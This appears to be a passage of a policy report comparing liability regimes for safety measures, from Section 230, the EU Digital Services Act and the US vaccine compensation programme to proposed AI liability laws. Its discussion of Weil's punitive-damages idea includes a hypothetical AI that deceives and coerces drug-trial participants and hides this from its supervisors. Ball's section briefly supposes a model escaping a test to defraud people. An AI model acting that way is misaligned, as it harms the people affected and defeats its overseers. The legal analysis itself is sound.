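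Judges have found narrower exceptions. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend put fake profiles of her on Yahoo, and an employee promised to have them removed, but nothing happened. Barnes argued that Yahoo had carelessly carried out a task it had taken on, under the same section 323 that governs other volunteers. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 blocked that claim but let her sue over the broken promise. A company can avoid liability for broken promises by promising less, as an ambulance service can. In a later case the same court let a woman sue a modelling website for not warning her that two men were using it to find victims to rape. The website had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source, and it could have warned her without changing anything its users had posted.

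More recently, plaintiffs have sued over how companies design their services. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was travelling, encouraged reckless driving. The Third Circuit went further in 2024, after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It held that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The reasoning resembles Ain's, because it makes a company that chooses what its users see responsible for that content. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* (Huddleston, 2026) warns of a new "moderator's dilemma". The comparison with Prodigy is only partly fair to the Third Circuit, because Prodigy was liable for a message it had failed to remove, whereas TikTok had allegedly pushed a dangerous video at a child.

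In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also weakened the protection that remains. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court ruled that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must therefore usually go through the whole lawsuit before it can appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, counts 2,400 social media addiction lawsuits that can now proceed. Mike Masnick, in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, puts the number above 3,000.

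Masnick thinks the court removed the most important part of the law, because a small website facing years of legal fees will delete the disputed message whether or not it would have won. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to …* (Cope, 2026) makes the same point about services without Meta's money. Both are right that the cost of a defence can deter people even when a1 is zero, as it might deter the walking club. But trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early. The companies have lost only the chance to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, which is most likely when the case is closer.

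### The European version

Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Services Act protects moderation more narrowly. Under the Act, a company that hosts other people's content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. Article 7, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, adds that a company does not lose this protection "solely because" it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, if it does so diligently and in good faith.

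| Can a victim sue the service over an illegal post? | It never looked | It screened but missed the post | It knew and left the post up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Section 230 | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Often yes |

Article 7 therefore solves Prodigy's problem but not the one that worried Wilkinson. In a 2011 case about eBay, the EU's highest court had already said that a company can acquire knowledge through its own investigation. A hypothetical forum receives 1,000 illegal posts a month and removes 95% of those it learns about.

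| | Relies on complaints | Also screens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal posts it learns about | 200 | 700 |
| Posts it removes | 190 | 665 |
| Known posts it wrongly leaves up | 10 | 35 |
| All illegal posts left up | 810 | 335 |

Screening removes more than half of the illegal posts that would otherwise have stayed up, but the forum now faces possible claims over 35 posts instead of 10. As with OpenAI's flags, the forum can reduce this risk by dealing properly with what it finds.

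The word "diligently" could also leave a company that screens carelessly worse off than one that never screens. The careless company might seem to lose the protection of Article 7, which the other company does not need. Courts can avoid that result by holding that poor screening does not, by itself, show that a company knew about a particular post.

The EU's Digital Services Act also gives companies reasons to act that Section 230 does not. Hosts must provide a way to report illegal content. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act therefore raises a0 for these platforms while limiting the increase in a1. It has applied in full only since February 2024, too recently to show whether this combination leaves victims better off.

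### A levy on vaccines

The best-documented case of liability driving out a useful but imperfect product is the American vaccine market in the 1980s. Parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it caused seizures and brain damage. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine such lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

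In 1986, Congress replaced most lawsuits over vaccine injuries with a compensation programme. A family first files a claim against the government, and a specialist judicial officer decides it. If the child suffered an injury on an official list within a set time after the dose, the officer presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. The family does not have to show in either case that anyone was careless. The money for awards comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it protects against. The programme also pays reasonable legal fees, often even when the family loses.

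A family that rejects the programme's decision can still sue the manufacturer for making a bad batch or giving an inadequate warning. But under *Bruesewitz*, the family cannot sue the company for failing to design a safer vaccine.

The programme had paid about $5 billion by the mid-2020s, and officials estimate that it compensates about one person for every million doses. If the average award, including fees, is about $400,000, compensation costs about 40 cents a dose, which helps explain why the fund has built up a large surplus. A very small charge on everyone who benefits can therefore pay for compensating the few people the vaccine injures.

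Manufacturers stayed in the market, and lawsuits over DTP fell sharply. The law probably contributed, but companies also later replaced the old whooping cough component with one that caused fewer reactions, which would have reduced claims anyway. The law did not prevent shortages of several childhood vaccines around 2001, which had other causes.

Hannah Bruesewitz, whose family brought the Supreme Court case, began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose in 1992, when she was six months old. Officials removed her seizure disorder from the list one month before her parents filed their claim, so her parents had to prove that the vaccine caused it, and they could not. The programme paid $126,800 for their lawyers and other costs, but nothing for Hannah's care. Scientists have since traced many seizure disorders that first appear after vaccination to a genetic mutation, so the officials may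 have had good reason to change the list. But when a fund pays only for injuries the vaccine caused, some families will face the same bills without help.

Claims also take longer than Congress intended. It set a basic target of 240 days, but many cases have taken years. The maximum payment for pain and suffering is still the $250,000 that Congress chose in 1986, though inflation has cut its value by about two-thirds. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, worried that manufacturers would have too little reason to improve their designs, because no regulator requires them to keep looking for better ones.

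### Anti-terrorism technology and the Las Vegas shooting

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies that made scanners and other security equipment feared that one missed bomb could bankrupt them, and insurers were reluctant to cover that risk. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets such companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security for liability protection before an attack happens. Officials consider whether the technology works, how large the potential liability is, and whether the company would withhold the technology without protection. Their assessment therefore addresses much the same question as the attribution-share model.

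Approval has two main levels. At the lower level, called designation, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department tells it to carry, and courts cannot award punitive damages. At the higher level, called certification, courts also presume that the seller is not liable at all. A victim can defeat that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application. Victims cannot sue the stadium or airport that bought the technology over its failure.

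The Act's best-known test came after a gunman fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into a music festival on 1 October 2017, killing 58 people that night. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival ground, and had hired a security firm for the festival whose services held the higher level of approval. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that the SAFETY Act protected it from their claims. It sought no money from them, but the public reaction was furious.

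MGM's legal argument had two weaknesses. The Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an attack was an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had not done so. The victims also blamed the hotel for letting the gunman bring more than 20 guns to his suite over several days, a claim that had little to do with the approved guards at the festival. No court decided either point, because MGM agreed in 2019 to a settlement that eventually came to $800 million, of which its insurers paid $751 million.

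The department has approved hundreds of technologies and services, including security plans for sports stadiums. This suggests that companies value the protection, but it does not show how many would have stayed out of the market without it. The cap has also never been fully tested after a large attack. If losses exceeded a cap, the victims would bear the excess, because the Act does not create a fund like the one for vaccines. MGM's experience also suggests that a company can badly damage its reputation by relying on legal protection against people who have just been shot.

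### Repairs made after an accident

If the walking club fitted a heated mirror after the fourth crash, the injured driver's lawyer might tell a jury that the club had admitted the old one was inadequate. A cautious club might then leave the frosted mirror up until the lawsuit ended. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, is meant to prevent this. It bars claimants in federal courts from using a later safety measure to prove earlier fault. The official commentary quotes an English judge who in 1869 objected to the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

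The rule does not change the duty of care. A claimant can still win with other evidence, and can tell the jury about the repair for other reasons, for example if the defendant insists that no repair was possible. The rule is therefore one of the protections that harm victims least, though some will lose a case that evidence of the repair would have won.

There is little direct evidence that Rule 407 leads to more repairs. Many people who own a dangerous staircase have never heard of the rule, and they would probably repair the stairs anyway, since a second accident there would be much harder to defend. The rule seems more likely to matter to a large company whose lawyers review each change to a product.

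California lets juries hear about safety changes made after an accident when the claim is for strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle maker had switched from an aluminium gearbox to an iron one after an accident, and the state's highest court let the jury hear about the change. The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. The Raine family's lawyers could rely on *Ault* to tell a California jury about OpenAI's later parental controls, at least for their strict liability claims. The Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court, where Rule 407 bars using such changes to prove that a product was defective, as well as to prove carelessness.

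Even in federal court, the rule protects the repair more reliably than the investigation that led to it. Many judges admit a company's internal report on what went wrong, because a report is not itself a safety measure. If a developer improves a classifier after a death, the family's lawyers can't use the improvement to prove fault, but the jury may still see the engineers' explanation of why the old version failed.

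### Roadside rescuers

Good Samaritan statutes protect people who help in an emergency. California passed the first American one in 1959 to reassure doctors who might otherwise drive past an accident, and every state now has some version. Most cover only unpaid help, and helpers remain liable for gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. People injured by a rescuer's ordinary carelessness therefore often receive no compensation.

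The wording of these laws can defeat their purpose. In 2004 Lisa Torti pulled a co-worker, Alexandra Van Horn, out of a crashed car in Los Angeles because she feared it would explode. Van Horn, who was left paralysed, sued Torti, saying that dragging her out had made her injuries worse. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the state's Good Samaritan law protected only people giving medical care, so the lawsuit could continue. That reading gave bystanders a reason not to pull people from crashed cars. Legislators rewrote the law the next year to cover other kinds of help.

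Chinese law has gone further since 2017, protecting voluntary emergency rescuers from liability for harm they cause, without an express exception for gross negligence. The change followed a case that began in 2006, when Peng Yu, a young man in Nanjing, helped a woman who had fallen at a bus stop and took her to hospital. She sued him for knocking her over. The judge ordered him to pay about 40% of her losses, reasoning partly that someone who had not hit her would have been unlikely to do so much for her. Chinese commentators blamed the decision for later incidents in which passers-by ignored injured people, although officials said in 2012 that Peng had admitted colliding with the woman.

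Such laws probably don't change behaviour much. In a 1963 American Medical Association survey, about half of doctors said they would stop at an accident, whether or not their state had a statute. David Hyman, in *Rescue Without Law* (2006), found that documented American rescues outnumbered documented refusals to attempt an easy rescue by hundreds to one. Refusals are less likely to leave a record, so the real ratio is probably lower, but his figures still suggest that fear of lawsuits stops few people from attempting a rescue.

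Many states also have newer Good Samaritan laws for drug overdoses, which protect a caller from prosecution for possessing drugs rather than from a lawsuit. Rees and colleagues (2019) estimated that these laws reduced opioid deaths by roughly a tenth, but the result was not statistically significant. Arrest is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit to someone whose friend is unconscious, so the older statutes could plausibly have a smaller effect.

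### Choosing whom to protect and who pays

| Law | Who qualifies | Must the helper still take care? | Who pays the victim | Does it protect inaction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 230 | Online services and their users | Mostly no | The person who posted, if anyone can find them | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Online hosts | Yes, once they know | The person who posted, or a host that ignored what it knew | Until the host knows |
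| Vaccine programme | Makers of listed vaccines | Yes, in production and warnings | A fund that vaccine buyers pay for | No |
| SAFETY Act | Sellers with government approval | Partly, through the approval process | The seller's insurer, up to a cap | No |
| Rule 407 | Anyone who makes a repair | Yes | The defendant, if other evidence proves fault | No |
| Good Samaritan statutes | Mostly unpaid rescuers | Usually only to avoid gross negligence | Often nobody | Bystanders seldom need it |

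Government approval is a good way to deny protection to useless measures, but it favours products that already work. A safeguard that starts out crude may need protection most before anyone can prove its value. The SAFETY Act partly deals with this by temporarily protecting technology that is still being tested. Section 230 avoids the problem by requiring no proof, so a new forum with one volunteer moderator gets the same protection as Meta.

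Protecting inaction from liability does little damage when the inactive party is a bystander, because the common law already does not require most bystanders to help. It does more damage when that party is a source of the risk. AOL did not write the advertisements that led strangers to threaten Kenneth Zeran, but it ran the boards that carried them and charged people to read them. A law can remove the penalty for screening without excusing a company that ignores repeated warnings, as the EU has tried to do. The company must then accept some risk of liability for what its own screening finds.

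The case for a compensation fund is strongest when a measure injures people who would otherwise have been safe. Most children injured by a vaccine would not have died of the disease, and vaccination protects everyone else, so it is fair to make all buyers contribute to the injured children's care. Someone harmed by a message that a filter missed would have been harmed without the filter too. Their claim is against whoever wrote the message, and perhaps against the service for running the board. A levy could still compensate them, but it would have to be charged for running the board, because a levy on filters would discourage people from using them.

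## Liability rules for AI compared

The illustrative numbers from the attribution-share model can be used to compare liability rules. The expected harm is 100, and a measure that costs 5 would remove 60 of it. But the company would pay 29 if it took the measure and only 20 if it did nothing.

Suppose a second, newer measure would cost another 10 and remove 30 of the remaining 40 of harm. Both measures are worth taking for society as a whole, because the total of harm and cost falls from 100 to 45 with the first and to 25 with both. The table gives the company's own cost under each rule.

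| Rule | Do nothing | First measure | Both measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original shares (0.2 idle, 0.6 after acting) | 20 | 29 | 21 |
| Safe harbour (share after acting falls to 0.3) | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Duty to monitor (share for idling rises to 0.6) | 60 | 29 | 21 |
| Uniform strict liability (share is always 1) | 100 | 45 | 25 |
| Negligence, if only the first measure is standard | 60 | 5 | 15 |
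| Blanket immunity (share is always 0) | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Under the safe harbour, the company gains by taking the first measure, but it stops there because the second measure costs 10 and then saves it only 9 in blame. A duty to monitor instead makes doing nothing more expensive, and the company takes both measures. It also takes both under strict liability, because its costs then equal everyone's combined costs.

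In the negligence row, courts expect the first measure because other companies already use it. A company without it pays for the 60 of harm the measure would have prevented, while a company with it pays nothing, so no company has a legal reason to add the second. Under blanket immunity, each measure costs a company money and saves it none, so a company that considers only its own costs takes no measures.

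These figures assume that courts make no mistakes and that the company stays in business however much it has to pay, and neither assumption is safe in practice.

### Why strict liability cannot help an outsider

All of this applies to a risk source. An outside intervener starts with a share of zero, and strict liability doesn't change that, because a walking club that puts up no mirror causes no crashes. If the club puts up the mirror, its cost is 5 at best, when a court still charges it nothing, and its expected cost is 45 at worst, when a court attributes every remaining crash to the mirror.

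Strict liability can therefore only make the club less willing to act. An outsider needs protection from blame for the harm that remains, and perhaps someone else to pay the 5.

### Certification in return for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has made the best-known proposal for an AI safe harbour. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

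His main argument concerns foreseeability. A company is usually liable only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, but almost everything people do takes intelligence, so it is hard to say which misuses of an intelligent machine would be unforeseeable. He compares AI to the telephone network, where someone defrauded by phone cannot sue the telephone company.

The comparison works better for some cases than others. A telephone line carries whatever its users say, whereas ChatGPT allegedly advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on improving an ammunition device. Ball's protection is also limited, since he accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. OpenAI would therefore probably still have been liable to Hugging Face. *Raine* is harder to place, because OpenAI calls Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT misuse and his family says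 the product itself caused the harm. Many of the chatbot lawsuits would depend on how "misuse" was defined.

California considered a broader version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a bill that made certification a full defence to claims for injury or property damage, except claims for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier. The analysis objected that immunity gives people less reason to be careful and makes victims bear losses that others caused. It also noted that prospective certifiers would audit their own independence from the AI industry.

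By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the protection from certification had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume a certified developer had been careful until the victim proved otherwise. The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was planning a new version with a different kind of legal protection.

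The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 with very little protection for developers left in it. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that meets the new standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for auditors, and no developer has to hire one. In the model, the first measure is worthwhile by itself only if the company's share after acting falls below 0.375. The new law seems unlikely to lower the share that far, because a jury could probably have heard about a good audit anyway.

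That may still be better than the original bill, because developers might capture their certifiers. A developer picks and pays its certifier, so certifiers may compete by setting weaker requirements. Suppose a lax certifier accepts a measure that costs 1 and removes only 10 of the 100, while a strict one insists on the measure that costs 5 and removes 60.

| Protection for certified companies | Cost with lax certifier | Cost with strict certifier |
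| --- | --- | --- |
| Full defence (share falls to 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Partial protection (share falls to 0.3) | 28 | 17 |

A company with a full defence chooses the lax certifier, and 90 of the harm remains. If it has only partial protection, it chooses the strict one because it still pays for some of what goes wrong. Ball relies on government oversight to stop a race to the bottom. That would help, but partial protection gives the company its own reason to want a good certifier. The presumption in the May 2025 bill was closer to partial protection than either the first or the last version of the bill.

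Other states are trying similar or milder versions. A Virginia law requires a study of independent verification (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot scheme. Citizen Portal reports that an Ohio draft bill would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court.

Safe harbours also leave some victims without compensation. Ball points out that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine programme. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund, but a poor one for protecting developers without a fund, because victims who could no longer sue would receive nothing.

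### Strict liability and the companies that cannot pay

Strict liability can remove a company's financial reason not to test, an advantage that the first table leaves out. In the earlier example of an untested flaw, testing and fixing it cost the company $110 million, while not looking cost $100 million. Testing cost more only because the company's own records doubled what it owed for each remaining injury. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whether or not it knew about the flaw, so testing and fixing it costs 30 + 40 = $70 million, and the company tests. Punitive damages for what the company knew could bring back part of the penalty for testing.

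*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that negligence law requires developers only to follow well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. If developers had to pay for all the harm their systems cause, they would have a reason to look for better methods. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

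Critics worry that strict liability would drive useful products off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot gives good advice to thousands of people who have no doctor but wrongly reassures a few. If it earns 30 and its maker expects to pay 45 in damages under strict liability, the maker will close it or make it refuse medical questions, even if it does 200 worth of good. Weil replies that governments should instead subsidise AI development that benefits others, because excusing developers from paying for the harm they do is a badly targeted subsidy. This reply is convincing where such a subsidy exists, but nobody currently pays OpenAI for each emergency that ChatGPT spots.

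Strict liability also depends on courts correctly determining what the product caused. A chatbot's maker should be liable for a death that the chatbot's encouragement brought about, but not for every suicide among its users. Many of those people would have died even without the chatbot, and holding the maker liable for their deaths would punish the company for having troubled customers.

A more basic problem is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the expected harm of 100 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 of damage, and that the first measure cuts this chance to 0.4%. A company worth 500 can lose at most 500, so its expected damages are 5 if it does nothing and 2 if it takes the measure. Since the measure itself costs 5, acting costs the company 7 in total, and it does nothing even though the law makes it liable for all the damage.

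Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the example, the measure starts to pay for itself once the company and its insurer together stand to lose more than about 833. If the law required cover for 2,000 and the insurer priced it accurately without adding a margin, the premium would be 20 without the measure and 8 with it, so the company would adopt the measure. The insurance can correct the incentive without covering the whole disaster, but victims would still not be fully compensated if the disaster happened.

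Insurers may refuse to cover AI developers. Ball describes a crisis in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford or find insurance. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that cannot find affordable cover must persuade investors to provide the money or not deploy its system. That seems reasonable for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but for an ordinary chatbot it would mostly protect the largest companies from competition.

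### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

No insurer could cover the worst AI disasters, and there might be no court afterwards to award damages. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for these risks when something smaller goes wrong. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm.

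Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts could not easily do this today, because they usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages and are reluctant to award 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He accepts that juries would find the 0.2% hard to estimate, but points out that a regulator would have to make a similar estimate earlier and with less evidence.

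The rule depends on smaller accidents happening first. If only half of the systems that carry this risk ever produce a lawsuit, developers will expect to pay $1 billion for a $2 billion risk. Some safety measures would make this shortfall worse. For example, a filter that stops small deceptions but would not stop a catastrophe reduces the number of lawsuits while leaving most of the danger in place.

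The damages would also depend partly on how much harm the company's own researchers thought was possible, so a developer might prefer that nobody write down an estimate. Outside experts could provide one at trial, but they would know less about the system. Near-miss damages would work better alongside a legal duty to investigate and report incidents, so that a company could not save money by staying ignorant.

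Weil rejects the American approach to nuclear accidents, which requires plant operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. He argues that a cap is tolerable when regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody can write equivalent safety rules for advanced AI. He also concedes that damages cannot address every risk. If one company's openly published model helps its rivals catch up, and a third company then cuts corners to stay ahead, no court will hold the first company liable.

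### The European directives

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies a form of strict liability to software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would be much weaker in Europe. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's reply is information, like the contents of a book.

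Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect arose because the manufacturer didn't supply a software update needed for safety. In the model, this exception raises the cost of leaving a known flaw unfixed. It would matter most for a company that had fixed a classifier in its newest AI model but left an older model running without the fix.

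Another provision protects improvement by not treating a product as defective merely because a better version exists. The Council of State made no such allowance for the Spanish police who were still using an old version of VioGén. The two provisions are in slight tension, and courts will have to distinguish updates that safety required from those that only made a good product better.

The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Smoke alarms are the obvious example, and a parental alert on a chatbot might be another. Judges need not apply this so harshly that the maker of any filter is liable for everything it misses. The basic test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect an alert to catch every case if its maker has said plainly that it won't.

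European courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence once a victim has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Companies therefore have much less reason to keep few records than they do in America. They keep one important defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company can't use this defence just because it failed to look for the defect, and member states may remove it.

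The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over carelessness. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European in the position of the Tumbler Ridge families would probably have to rely on national negligence law to claim that a company should have called the police.

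### Bills before Congress

American federal bills differ in whom they would protect. All the bills described here will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would limit the liability of developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about its model, including known weaknesses, and keep it up to date. It would remain liable for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. The documentation requirement would encourage disclosure, which Ramakrishnan fears lawsuits discourage. But the protection does not depend on how much the developer reduces harm, so a company could describe a flaw accurately, leave it unfixed and still be protected when a radiologist who used the tool is sued.

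The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings. They would also be strictly liable for defects that make a product unreasonably dangerous, including when customers misuse it in foreseeable ways. Contracts could not waive rights under the bill. A victim who blames the design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which would make it harder to condemn a safeguard by comparing it with a perfect one.

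The bill also lets a victim recover from the business that deployed an AI system if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. That gives hospitals and schools a reason to buy from developers that can pay, though it is hard on a school that chose carefully. A business that alters a system would normally take on the developer's liability, but not if the alteration *solely* reduces a risk. A school could therefore add a self-harm filter to a chatbot without taking on that liability. The word "solely" may cause trouble, since most filters also block some harmless messages.

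The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect evaluators from lawsuits, but not developers or the businesses that use their systems. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess their defences against catastrophic risks at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model could pass even if some risk remained. If a catastrophe happened, nobody could sue the evaluator unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury.

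The case for protecting evaluators is strong, because they are outside interveners and can avoid all blame by declining to evaluate. But evaluators whom nobody can sue may become careless. Under the bill, the government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. An evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. The first version of SB 813 had no such exception, so California's attorney general could have removed a certifier whenever a certified model caused significant harm, however careful the certifier had been.

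Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*), and LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*).

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, has not been introduced. The company's head of federal affairs said that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the bill would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". A developer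 would have even more reason to hire a lax certifier if a later law made the audit a defence in court.

The draft would also require the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. The judge would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. An official who blocked a model would therefore have to answer for the harm of doing so, with no formal weight given to the harm prevented. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised changes.

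Most recent federal proposals would leave ordinary negligence claims alone. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure and auditing, but would let them keep laws that apply to everyone. Ball's draft federal statute also favours preserving state common law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another bill that would do the same, and would fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations. A fine of that size would remove most of the advantage developers gain by not looking for problems.

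Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the law as a response to concerns that existing law might not deal adequately with AI.

### A duty to warn with a way to discharge it

None of these bills clearly settles whether OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report some incidents to law enforcement within 24 hours, but it defines incidents as events such as stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes. The shooting's toll was below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

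A narrower rule could copy the safe harbour for California's therapists. A company whose reviewers found a serious threat would be liable if it stayed silent but protected if it reported the threat carefully. Suppose the expected harm is 100 and a silent company would be liable for 60% of it. If a report cost 5 and ended that liability, the company would report, since 5 is less than 60.

Companies might still over-report, but a fee for false reports could reduce that danger. In the earlier hypothetical, lowering the threshold from high to low added roughly 2,000 false reports for each extra attacker identified. If a company expected to pay $10 million for each attacker it failed to report, a fee of slightly more than $5,000 per false report would make it more expensive to lower the threshold than to keep it high. The company would still make the reports at the high threshold, where there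 are only about 12 false reports for each attacker and the fees come to about $62,000 per attacker.

The fee charges companies for honest mistakes. Someone must also decide which reports were false, which is difficult when a police visit may have prevented the harm. A company could avoid both the fee and the duty to report by switching off its classifier. The duty to report must therefore come with a duty to monitor, at least for the largest chatbots, and that means accepting some surveillance of private conversations.

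### Matching the rule to the measure

| Safety measure | Rule that suits it | Problem that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and other standard safeguards | Negligence tied to industry practice | No legal reason to go further |
| Tests for dangers that few have studied | Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers may not offer cover |
| Fixes for models already in use | Liability for missing safety updates | Courts must decide which updates safety required |
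| Review of flagged threats | A duty that a careful report discharges | Over-reporting and loss of privacy |
| New safeguards that start out crude | Partial, temporary safe harbour | Some victims recover less |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Immunity except for serious misconduct, with licensing | Victims depend on the developer being able to pay |

Strict liability is the best default for harm that an AI product causes, provided the developer or its insurer can pay. It is a bad rule for harm that the product fails to prevent, such as an illness that a chatbot did not recognise in someone who would not have seen a doctor anyway. Negligence suits those cases better, because the company is then liable only if it did not handle the conversation with reasonable care.

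The safe harbour for crude safeguards should be temporary because permanent protection discourages companies from adding the second measure in the first table. But with the original shares, a company that lost its protection would pay 29 if it kept its first safeguard, 21 if it added the second, and 20 if it used neither, so it would drop the safeguard it had. The protection should therefore end only when going without a safeguard has become more expensive, either because a statute requires one or because so many companies have adopted one that a jury would call its absence careless.
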